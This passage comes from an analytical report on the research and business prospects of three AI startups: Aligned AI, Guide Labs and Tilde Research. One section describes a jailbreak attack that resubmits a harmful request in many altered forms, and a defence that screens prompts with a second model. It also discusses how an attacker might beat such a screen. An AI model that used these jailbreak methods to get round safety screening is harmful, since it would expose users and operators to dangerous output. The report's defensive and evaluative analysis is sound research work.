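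All these results come from Aligned AI itself. Because the company kept the algorithm private, outside researchers could build something similar but could not repeat the experiments exactly. Keeping it private protects a product the company hopes to license, but leaves cautious buyers with little independent evidence.

### The search for a use

In summer 2023, Gorman described a project larger than a licensed algorithm. Lev-Ram (2023) reported in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up* that her team was building an alternative to OpenAI, a model that would learn "concepts that correspond to ours". Gorman said the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle.

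That September, Aligned AI won a prize at CogX, a technology festival, for two tools that dealt with gender bias. EquitAI constrains a language model to produce text without gender bias, and faAIr measures the bias of different models and ranks them. An employer that uses a language model to write job advertisements and worries about discrimination claims could be a customer for these tools. But a company that buys EquitAI already knows to watch for gender bias, while the 2022 thesis was about systems that go wrong in ways nobody has foreseen.

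Content moderation, a use Gorman suggested to Kahn, may have been a better fit for ACE. People trying to evade a filter keep inventing new insults, so the data keep changing, and websites already employ moderators who could say which of two interpretations is right. The company also had a product called ClassifAI, which EnSpire Oxford lists with ACE and EquitAI but does not describe. The name suggests software that sorts content into categories.

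A fourth line of work dealt with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety rules. In 2022 the company released an open-source tool for screening prompts, and claimed in its press release to be the first to do so. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version against an attack that submits a harmful request in many slightly altered forms until one gets through.

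Their defence puts a second language model in front of the chatbot to check each prompt several times for dangerous requests and signs of trickery. Each "dangerous" verdict adds two points and each "safe" verdict subtracts one. The system blocks any prompt with a positive total, which means more than a third of the verdicts were "dangerous".

Judging each prompt repeatedly makes an unreliable model much more dependable. Suppose the model judges every prompt 25 times, as the smaller of the two models in the study did, and the verdicts are independent. A harmful prompt that it flags only 60 per cent of the time then has a more than 99 per cent chance of being stopped, while a harmless prompt that it flags 10 per cent of the time has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of getting through.

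The researchers recreated the attack and took 1,000 prompts that had succeeded against the smaller model. When the same model acted as judge, it blocked 99.8 per cent of them. It also blocked all 1,045 successful prompts published with the original attack. Of 250 normal prompts, it wrongly blocked one, a request for dating advice. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, blocked none of the normal prompts after judging each five times. With only 250 prompts, however, even a result of zero is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, which could mean as many as 15,000 mistakes a day for a service that receives a million normal prompts daily.

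The attackers in this test were trying to beat the chatbot and did not know about the screen. Armstrong and colleagues argue that beating both would be hard, because a prompt garbled enough to confuse the screen may also be too garbled for the chatbot to answer. Their argument is plausible for this attack, but an attacker who could practise against the screen would be a harder test.

### Why a cheap method is hard to sell

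The screen consists of a short instruction, a rule for adding up verdicts and someone else's language model. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that developers could add versions of it cheaply, and they released the code for free. This was good for safety, and it fitted Gorman's wish to reach developers outside the large labs. But a customer will not pay more for a licence than it would cost to build a substitute, and a competent engineer could probably build one within days.

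Economists call a related problem Arrow's information paradox. A buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without learning it, and after learning it has no need to pay. Sellers usually respond with patents, which let them reveal a method and still charge for it, or with services such as maintenance and support. A startup could charge for keeping a screen up to date as attacks change, but it would then be running a security business, which needs different staff from an alignment lab.

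ACE was harder to copy, and the company had applied for a patent on it. But a developer with a generalisation problem could also try a similar published method, such as DivDis, or collect more varied training data. Collecting more data is least practical where mistakes endanger people, as with robots and cars, so a licence for ACE should be worth most in those markets. Buyers there would also demand the most proof, and a 72 per cent score on a video game would do little to convince them.

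Many potential buyers may also expect the problem to go away as models improve. In the comments on *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong described a standoff between people who think AI will get good enough at one skill after another and people, like himself, who think each improvement patches a fundamental flaw that soon reappears elsewhere. He admitted that both sides can see the evidence as strongly confirming their view. A developer who takes the first view has no reason to pay for ACE, even if it works.

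### What happened next

No customer's name appears in Lev-Ram's article, Kahn's article or the company's press release. EnSpire Oxford says that ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI became "IP, patents, and products", but does not identify any granted patents. None of these sources gives the size of the staff. Gorman and Armstrong are the only authors who list Aligned AI as their employer on both the CoinRun and the prompt-screening papers, though the company may have other staff who don't write papers.

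The Companies House entry *ALIGNED AI LIMITED* (company number 13798390), in the UK's official register, lists the company as active. But the entry's last confirmation statement, a routine filing that confirms a company's details, is dated 28 March 2024. The latest accounts covered 2022, and the next were due by 30 September 2024. This information is too old to establish the company's current legal status.

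In August 2025, Aligned AI announced on Bluesky a paper on "AI Chaperones", software that uses a language model to detect when someone is forming an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot and to intervene. In November 2025, it advertised a technology podcast hosted by its CEO, Rebecca Gorman. Neither post shows whether the company had any revenue, and nothing in these sources shows that it has closed.

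In August 2026, Armstrong proposed a new research programme or company to work on what he now calls value generalisation. He did not mention the current state of Aligned AI in the piece. His thesis is much the same as in 2022, but Aligned AI had hoped to add alignment to other people's systems, whereas a company might now sell complete AI models with value generalisation built in, if the work succeeds and proves safe.

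Armstrong illustrated what current AI lacks by describing a plucked chicken to Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale, stupid fellow, which the model took for a human. A commenter objected that a person in the room would have seen the chicken, while the model had only a few misleading words. The example is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would generalise if it could see the chicken.

Armstrong also makes a new argument for a company rather than a research institute. He now believes that a method for generalising values would also make AI more capable, and that nobody could separate the two effects. A company can keep such a method secret or patent it, then license it only to organisations it trusts. Gorman had originally hoped to reach "everybody else", not just trusted organisations.

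He would give ownership of the company's inventions to an independent ethics board, which could block their use, to help the company resist the temptation to sell something dangerous. He doubts that this would be enough, citing OpenAI's experience, because a board has little power if the staff can leave together and continue the work elsewhere. So he would also let the board order a "pivot to immediate profit", in which the company gives up its dangerous research and sells the safer ideas it had discarded.

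Investors would find the plan hard to accept, because the board would own the patents they might fall back on if the researchers left.

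## Selling a model built to be understood: Guide Labs

Guide Labs trains its own language model, Steerling-8B, and wants customers to use it in place of an ordinary one, whereas Aligned AI hoped to add its algorithm to other companies' models. The model's selling point is that users can see which concepts contributed to each part of an answer and turn those concepts up or down. This approach costs more than licensing an algorithm because the company has to train a whole model and make it good enough to attract customers.

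### The case against explaining a finished model

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting text, not for storing what it learns in pieces a person would recognise, so researchers who look inside it afterwards may see structure that isn't there. Adebayo illustrates this with feature attribution methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected an image-recognition model's answer. He shows the output of fifteen such methods on a model whose last layer has been replaced with random numbers. The model is broken, but the highlighted pictures still look like sensible explanations.

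*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's main technical paper, extends the argument to other tools. A probe, a small classifier that looks for a concept in a model's activations, can find information that the model never uses. A model's written reasoning can be plausible without matching the computation behind its answer. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models that work differently inside, so an explanation of one may be wrong for the other.

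The paper therefore sets five conditions for calling a model "inherently interpretable". The concepts in an explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output. The explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes a concept, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. The concepts' names must be accurate, and the explained part must account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

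These criticisms are good reasons to distrust an untested explanation, but weaker reasons to buy a new model, because researchers can also test explanations of a model that has already been trained by changing a feature and watching the output. Tools for trained models work on the models customers already have, whereas Guide Labs has to persuade customers to switch.

### Atlas: labelling the training data

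Guide Labs needed a huge amount of text labelled with readable concepts to train a model around them, so it built a labelling system called Atlas.

The team began with 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, mostly a paragraph or so long. Mistral Small, an existing language model, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 tags. A passage about Pokémon, for instance, got "gaming", "random-generation" and "how-to". This produced 14 million different tags. Software grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", discarded the incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list had 33,732 concepts, including some extra labels for tone and other attributes. The team then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the training data. It also released FineWeb Atlas, a smaller labelled collection of 10 billion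 tokens (words or parts of words).

Madsen and colleagues checked whether people could recognise the concepts. Nine annotators had to name concepts from their most characteristic words alone. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases and called 17 per cent incoherent. In a blind comparison, annotators rated the fit of Atlas's names at an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for human-written names. Atlas seems good at naming coherent concepts, but the comparison covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1 per cent of the list.

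The labels on individual chunks are less reliable. The same Mistral model that wrote the original tags rated the labels' relevance at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. In earlier checks, though, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model did.

### Writing in blocks

Steerling-8B generates text by diffusion, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. During training, it learns to restore masked tokens from the unmasked ones. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and repeatedly fills in the position it is most confident about until the block is full, then starts the next block. Each token can depend on tokens on both sides of it within its block and on earlier blocks, but not on later blocks.

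Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because a concept such as tenancy law usually takes a phrase to express, and a phrase is easier to steer while several of its tokens are still undecided. The mask is also useful for explanations. The model has learned to treat a mask as "no information here", so researchers can compare a word in the prompt with a mask to see how much the word mattered. But the concept layer does not depend on diffusion, and the team has also built it into left-to-right models.

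### The concept layer

Steerling-8B processes text through 32 layers, which produce a list of 4,096 numbers for each position, called the hidden state. An ordinary model turns this list directly into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

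The known concepts are the 33,732 from Atlas. The model can use another 101,196 for patterns that Atlas did not label. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding concepts for British spelling, broken Unicode (garbled characters) and the word "you" in six languages. The residual is whatever the concepts do not capture.

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it is present, and a direction, which is another list of 4,096 numbers. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the formula for a concept's effect on a token's score:

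contribution of concept *c* to token *y* = *a* × (*v* · *w*)

Here *a* is the concept's activation, *v* is its direction, and *w* is the list of weights the model uses to score token *y*. The dot means multiplying *v* and *w* entry by entry and adding the results. If a concept for marine life has an activation of 0.8, and *v* · *w* is 2.5 for the token "whale", the concept adds 2 points to the score of "whale". The contributions of all the concepts and the residual add up exactly to the token's score.

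Training rewards the model for predicting text well and for activating known concepts where Atlas found them. It also pushes the discovered concepts to capture what the known ones miss, with as little overlap as possible. One difficulty is that Atlas labels whole chunks, while the model needs an activation for each token. The team solves this by calculating the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk:

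*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a chunk probability of 0.875. The model can therefore satisfy the label by activating the concept strongly at just one token.

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any token. A person could read through all 160, though most users would look only at the largest few.

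### Suppressing a concept

In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) give an example from the company's chat platform. They asked the model to describe a computer scientist, and the answer was heavily male. They then searched the list of concepts, suppressed one called "Person-Role Nouns" and ran the request again. The new description was gender-neutral.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula could produce this result. Suppose "he" scores 5.0 and "they" scores 4.2 at some position, and the concept contributes 1.5 points to the score for "he" and 0.2 to the score for "they". Setting the concept's activation to zero reduces the scores to 3.5 and 4.0, so "they" becomes the more likely word.

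Steerling-8B's own method is more forceful. It pushes the hidden state away from the concept and lowers the scores of tokens that the concept favours. It leaves other tokens alone, because subtracting a concept would raise the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. For a concept about academic publishing, those opposite tokens included "problem" and "breakpoints".

Plant and Guo concluded that people could be more confident in using this chatbot to support hiring, but one description is poor evidence for that. A model can avoid gendered words and still rank women's applications lower because of the colleges or hobbies they mention, so an employer would need to test the rankings.

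Users can also steer the model by amplifying a concept. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The concepts became much more prominent, and text quality fell by about a sixth, according to a judge model. But prompting the model for the concept may work just as well. Madsen and colleagues compared the two methods using a combined score for how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. Before the last 150 billion tokens of training, prompting scored 1.156 out of 2 and steering scored 1.020. The remaining training, which included practice at responding to steering, raised the steering score to 1.148, slightly below the earlier model's prompting score.

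Plant and Guo accept that a prompt can often replace amplification. They think suppression is harder to replace, because it can still work when the prompt pushes the model towards the unwanted output. The main evidence is in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The base model gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of a set of prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. The team cut this to 29 per cent by suppressing the relevant concepts, or by copying in the pattern of concepts behind the reply "I cannot help with that". A LLaMA-8B model that the team had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples gave harmful answers more often than this.

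That is a large reduction for a method that needs no retraining, but 29 per cent would still be far too high for a public chatbot. The figures also cover only harmful prompts. Copying in a refusal would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too, so a customer would need a way to decide when to do so and would want to know how often it went wrong.

### Tracing an answer to the prompt and the training data

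Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients, an existing feature attribution method, to find which words in a prompt mattered. The software starts with the model's representation of a mask, moves in small steps to its representation of the real word, and adds up the effects on the output. The mask is a better starting point than the zeros researchers often use, because the model has seen it in training. But the steps in between are blends of a mask and a word, which the model has not seen. The method therefore only partly meets the company's own condition that training should prepare the model for the changes used to explain it.

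To trace an answer to the training data, the system converts each chunk of the answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. It then searches an index of the 11 billion training chunks for the closest matches. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), described these matches as the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues are more careful, saying that the method measures similarity and does not estimate what caused the output.

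The difference matters for copyright, one of the uses the company has suggested. A developer can use a close match to spot an answer that resembles a protected text, but the match doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that text, because the model may have learned the same thing from many other documents. A publisher seeking payment for its text's influence on an answer would need stronger evidence.

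In *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) tried a more direct method in a separate family of models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). PRISM builds each prediction from a few "prototypes", each standing for a group of similar training examples. The trace is therefore part of the computation and is available as soon as the model produces a token. The models stayed within 5 per cent of ordinary ones on prediction error and standard tests. A prototype still points to a group of examples rather than one decisive document, and Steerling-8B does not use this method.

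### How good is Steerling-8B?

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B on 23 February 2026. It has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company said the model performed within range of models trained on two to seven times more data.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a June summary of the technical paper, compares the company's model with six open models of similar size. The MMLU benchmark tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems.

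| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

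The company says Steerling-8B is within about 10 per cent of these models on average. That is roughly right, since the six average 57.8, but Steerling-8B is almost 16 points behind OLMo 2. The company also says its model is ahead of those with comparable compute budgets. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about the same compute as those two and is 10 points ahead of Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also the most similar model in the table, because it too generates text by diffusion.

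The concept layer may not have caused that gap. Madsen and colleagues report mistakes in the main training run, and a better-planned run might do considerably better with the same layer. They masked too much of the text in the later stages, and the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. They also included too little maths and code, and noticed only at the end. The final 150 billion tokens of training repaired some of the damage, raising the GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

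A customer would probably use the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained further to follow requests. It averages 33.6 on a different set of six tests, against 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for LLaMA3, which are also small models, from 2024 and 2025. It is far from able to replace a leading model on difficult work. It answers about half of GSM8K's school math problems correctly, while Adebayo mentions that leading AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

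### Does the concept layer cost more as models grow?

A customer might accept a small drop in ability, but a drop that grew with the size of the model would be a serious problem. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and block-diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. For each of these families, they trained four to six sizes of model at each of four compute budgets. They compared the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error, that each family achieved.

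Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer adds a small, fixed overhead "across three orders of magnitude of compute", but its experiments cover much less than that. The compute budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for models without the layer and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for models with it, so the two ranges overlap only across a factor of ten. Steerling-8B itself used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest budget in the experiments. The team did not train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so the claim that the overhead stays fixed at that size is an extrapolation.

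The fitted curves are also steeper for models with the concept layer. In the left-to-right models, loss scales with compute to the power of −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. In the diffusion models, the exponents are −0.053 and −0.072. These steeper slopes overstate how fast models with the layer improve, because the layer handicaps the smallest models most. It makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The paper sensibly doesn't claim that models with the layer would eventually overtake the others, though the curves taken literally imply it.

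The curves predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The forecast was 2.61 and the result was 2.72, which is slightly worse. The difference is equivalent to the model choosing among about 12 per cent more equally likely tokens at each position than forecast. Such a forecast could be useful to a company planning a larger model, because it would know roughly what loss to expect before paying for the training run.

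### What "interpretable" was measured to mean

The claim that larger models become easier to understand rests on four measures, all of which improved with compute in the small models.

| Measure | Forecast from small models | Steerling-8B | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
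| Share of the prediction attributed to concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and its most favoured tokens, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

These are reasonable checks on whether the concept layer works. Training directly rewarded the first three, so their improvement with more model capacity and data is not very surprising. None of them tests whether people who read the explanations can spot the model's mistakes or make better decisions, which is what a customer would be paying for.

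On the third measure, 12.4 per cent of Steerling-8B's prediction comes from the residual, or 10.7 per cent after instruction tuning. The other 88 or 89 per cent includes the discovered concepts, which had no names when training began, so the named Atlas concepts must account for less than that, though this measure doesn't show how much less.

The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the known concepts add 10 points to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 9, and the residual adds 1, then the final score is 2. Half of that comes from the residual, but the measure attributes 95 per cent of the prediction to concepts.

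A deeper problem is that the residual cancels the concept layer's errors. It is defined as the hidden state minus the concepts, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If the layer wrongly activates the concept "marine life" in a sentence about tax, the model writes exactly what it would have written anyway. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues described a design without a residual, in which every prediction had to go through concepts. The team later tested this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but kept the residual because the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was about 0.31 without it and 0.36 with it.

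A critic raised a similar concern in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, arguing that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Suppressing a concept does change the output, so the concepts have some effect. But that result doesn't show how the model reached an output when no one intervened, which is what a user reading an explanation wants to know.

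Removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests, which is the best evidence for the company. Training sometimes dropped the residual at random, which forced useful information into the concepts. So the concepts probably contain most of what the model needs for those tests, although some of it may be in concepts nobody has named.

Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step of the model's computation. The 32 layers before it determine which concepts are activated, and they work much as they do in any other model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and promise to explain particular outputs, not the whole network.

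### What the training run cost

A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 8 billion × 1.35 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

A chip that performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 45,000 hours for this. At $2.50 an hour, the run would cost roughly $110,000. This is the minimum for one successful run on fast chips, excluding failed runs, smaller experiments, labelling and salaries.

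The real run took much longer. Guide Labs used 320 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours, for the first 1.2 trillion tokens. An A100 cannot reach 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second even in theory, and the chips in this run averaged about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this stage would have cost about $400,000, and the last 150 billion tokens would bring the total to around $450,000 if training continued at the same speed. The company may have paid less, because A100s are older and often cheaper to rent.

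Labelling probably added little to the computing bill. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so applying Atlas's 600-million-parameter labelling model to 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than 3 per cent of the compute for training Steerling-8B. The staff time to design Atlas would have cost far more.

A team of nine could therefore train this model for about 5 per cent of its $9.3 million seed round. Matching LLaMA3's compute, which was sixteen times as much, would cost about $7 million at the same rates and leave little for salaries. Until it has more money, Guide Labs needs customers who will accept a weaker model because they can inspect it.

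### Looking for those customers

Lending looks like a natural market because lenders may have to explain rejections to applicants. Steerling-8B could show which concepts raised the score of the word "reject", but these might not give the applicant the reason they need, since earlier layers determine which concepts activate. Lenders have simpler scoring models in which anyone can read the weight given to income or missed payments. A readable language model would be more useful to them for documents that those models can't handle, such as letters explaining a gap in someone's income.

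Science may suit the approach better. Researchers, including Ismail, have already built concept layers into models of proteins and single cells. A biologist might want to know which concepts a model has learned as well as what it predicts, and could test a promising concept with an experiment. But such a customer would need a model trained on biological data, so Guide Labs would have to sell its training method and expertise.

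The company's release strategy fits that kind of business. Anyone can download Steerling-8B's weights and test the company's claims. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* ran the model on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer. But the software package Guide Labs released with the weights only runs the model. It does not include the training code, and people who want to train or fine-tune a model have to contact the company.

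Guide Labs loses few sales by giving away an 8-billion-parameter model, because customers can already download stronger ones. The training code, the labelled data and the 808-gigabyte index for finding similar training documents are harder to copy.

In June 2026 the company launched Clarity, a chat platform that runs the instruction-tuned model. It has a panel showing the concepts and similar training data behind each chunk of an answer, and a button for steering. Madsen and colleagues mention an API, which would let other companies' software send requests to the platform. Clarity opened as an invitation-only research preview, and Plant and Guo asked companies that wanted interpretable AI for their own fields to get in touch about partnerships. They gave no prices and named no customers.

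The technical paper, posted to a public research archive in August 2026, names no customers either. It presents Steerling-8B as evidence that the research programme is viable. The next steps it proposes are to train models with rewards for using the right concepts and to apply the method to AI agents.

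## Using knowledge of model internals to improve training: Tilde Research

Guide Labs had to train a whole model before it had anything to offer customers. Tilde Research began with tools for models that others had already trained, and later turned to the training process. Its main 2026 paper is about an optimizer, the part of the training software that determines how much to change each of a model's weights after every batch of data.

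Tilde's tools included steering controls and what Simplify calls interpreter models. An interpreter model is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the two terms interchangeably. A company might prefer steering to retraining the model, which costs more, or to adding another instruction to a long prompt. Tilde also built Activault, a system for storing the activations that researchers collect to train SAEs. Simplify says Activault makes activations four to eight times cheaper to store.

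### Keeping regular expressions out of test code

Benchify, a startup that used language models to write fuzz tests, could not stop its model from writing regular expressions. A fuzz test runs a program on many varied inputs to find bugs. Benchify had noticed that a test was much more likely to be free of false alarms when the model used ordinary text-handling functions instead. It tried banning regular expressions in the prompt, but the prompt was already long, and rewording it to fix this problem made the model ignore other instructions. Asking a second model to rewrite the tests didn't solve the problem either.

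Adam Karvonen, an interpretability researcher, spotted the problem and worked on it with Tilde. Their December 2024 case study, *Sieve*, steered small open models using SAE features that respond to regular expressions. For Google's Gemma, they used SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for free. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they trained new ones on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. Tilde puts the computing time at around nine hours on an A100 chip, which would cost about $23 at the rental price assumed for Guide Labs.

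The most successful kind of steering was conditional. At each token, the software checked whether the regular-expression feature was active, and did nothing if it was not. If it was, the software changed the model's activation:

new activation = *x* − *s* × (*x* · *d*) × *d*

Here *x* is the original activation, *d* is the feature's direction (with a length of 1), and *s* sets the strength. When *s* is 1, the software removes only the part of the activation that lies along the regular-expression direction. By contrast, an instruction in the prompt can affect every token.

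Karvonen and his co-authors compared this with a constant push along the same direction and with two methods that don't need an SAE. One takes its direction from the difference between activations on contrasting examples, and the other from a linear probe trained on labelled examples. They generated 200 outputs per method and ran the MMLU test to check whether steering had damaged the model's general knowledge. They claimed "Pareto dominance" for the SAE methods, meaning that no alternative matched them on both reducing regular expressions and preserving quality. But with 200 outputs, a measured rate near 50 per cent could be off by about 7 percentage points either way, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

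The comparison also left out an obvious alternative, in which Benchify would use a few lines of code to detect regular expressions, throw away any test that contained one, and ask the model for another. Karvonen had not considered this and suspected that it would work well. But he pointed out that the model would have to rewrite a whole block, because by the time it writes a regular expression, it has often written the surrounding code to work with one.

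Throwing away bad outputs gets expensive when a customer has many rules. If a model breaks each of *k* rules with probability *p*, independently, the average number of attempts it needs is:

attempts = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that breaks a rule 10 per cent of the time needs an average of 1.11 attempts to produce an output that follows it. With twenty such rules it needs 8.2 attempts, or only 1.2 if steering cuts each failure rate to 1 per cent. So steering could be worth buying for a customer with many rules, provided that twenty adjustments at once don't damage the model. Karvonen was more interested in rules that no simple program can check. Those are harder to enforce by other means, but the buyer would also find it harder to tell whether the steering was working.

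Benchify had not put the system into production when the researchers discussed the study that December. It was busy with parts of its software unrelated to machine learning. Sieve also needs access to a model's activations, so it can't steer a model that a customer reaches only through another company's API. One reader expected the problem to disappear as larger models got better at following long lists of instructions, in which case Tilde's market would shrink with every new generation of models.

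### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

SAEs soon did poorly in broader comparisons. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested methods for steering two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for detecting concepts. Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, was among the best for detection. SAEs were "not competitive" on either task.

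Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the SAEs that Sieve used on Gemma, published its own negative results in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples, and found that linear probes on the model's ordinary activations did better than probes on SAE features. It then made SAE research a lower priority. The team argued that if SAEs split activations into a complete set of clean concepts, the probes on SAE features should have done better. Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect set of concepts might not help a probe generalise. That is a fair defence of SAEs as a scientific tool, but a customer who wants to block harmful requests will buy the detector that works better.

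Another difficulty for sellers is that a feature people can easily name may not steer a model well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) examined 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between interpretability and usefulness for steering. Choosing features by how much they changed the model's next-token predictions improved steering by about 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method, but the link with interpretability vanished among the chosen features. A company therefore could not assume that readable controls would also be powerful.

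*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts AxBench. In its experiments, SAEs performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, once the researchers had selected and labelled the features properly. But proper selection takes labelled examples and expert work, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they find features without either. SAEs are probably most useful where good labelled examples are hard to get. Benchify's problem may have been such a case, though one reader estimated a roughly 30 per cent chance that ordinary probes would have done better with a better dataset.

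By late 2026, some researchers doubted that they needed SAEs to find readable units. The usual argument for SAEs is that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neither result shows that neurons are better for steering. But anyone can examine the neurons of an open model for free, so a company selling access to SAE features would have to show that its features do something neurons can't.

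All this made it hard to build a business on selling SAE features alone. Prompting is free and works better for most purposes, and a customer with labelled data can train a probe in minutes. Goodfire, which had far more money than Tilde, had withdrawn support for its SAE demonstration and API by February 2026.

### From reading models to building them

Tilde's later releases were mostly about making models faster and better. It reverse-engineered sparse attention, in which a model attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Distill Intelligence reports that this work revealed hidden "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. In a talk at Stanford about a project called Telescope, Tilde promised examples of how tracing circuits inside large models had guided its choices of architecture and training method.

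Tilde released MoMoE, open-source software for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Laguna-XS.2, for example, has 33.4 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token. This saves computation, but the chips spend more of their time moving data. According to Distill Intelligence, Tilde said MoMoE ran models up to 70 per cent faster than existing software, trained them up to 20 per cent faster and used up to 90 per cent less memory. A later free library from other researchers trained models roughly two to four times as fast as MoMoE and another older package.

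### How the Muon optimizer leaves neurons unused

The Aurora optimizer is more closely connected to Tilde's original interest in what happens inside a model. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) started from a fault they had noticed in models trained with Muon, a 2024 optimizer that has become popular for large language models.

A model stores most of its parameters in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. During training, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each number to reduce the model's error. Averaged over recent steps, the gradient usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in the others. Muon evens out these strengths:

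*M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ  →  update = *UV*ᵀ

Here *M* is the averaged gradient. The formula on the left splits it into directions, *U* and *V*, and their strengths, Σ. Muon discards the strengths, so the update is equally strong in every direction. Muon then multiplies the update by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts it from the matrix.

The fault affects "tall" matrices, which have more rows than columns. In each layer of a language model, a block called the MLP contains two of these, and every neuron in the block has its own row in each. Within these matrices, only those two rows affect the neuron's output, so the neuron learns very little if Muon barely changes them.

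In a square matrix, equalising the directions also gives every row of the update the same length, so no neuron misses out. In a tall matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, the squared lengths of the rows always add up to *n*, but some rows can get much more than others. Dewulf and colleagues prove a limit on what a neuron with a weak gradient can receive:

squared length of a row in the update ≤ (length of that row in *M* ÷ smallest strength in Σ)²

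If the rows of *M* for three neurons are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0.1, 0.1), both strengths are about 10, so Muon's update is almost exactly *M* divided by 10. The squared lengths of the update's rows are about 1, 1 and 0.0002, while an equal share would be 0.67 each. The third neuron, which had a weak gradient, gets almost no update. It therefore keeps contributing little to the output, which tends to keep its gradient weak at the next step.

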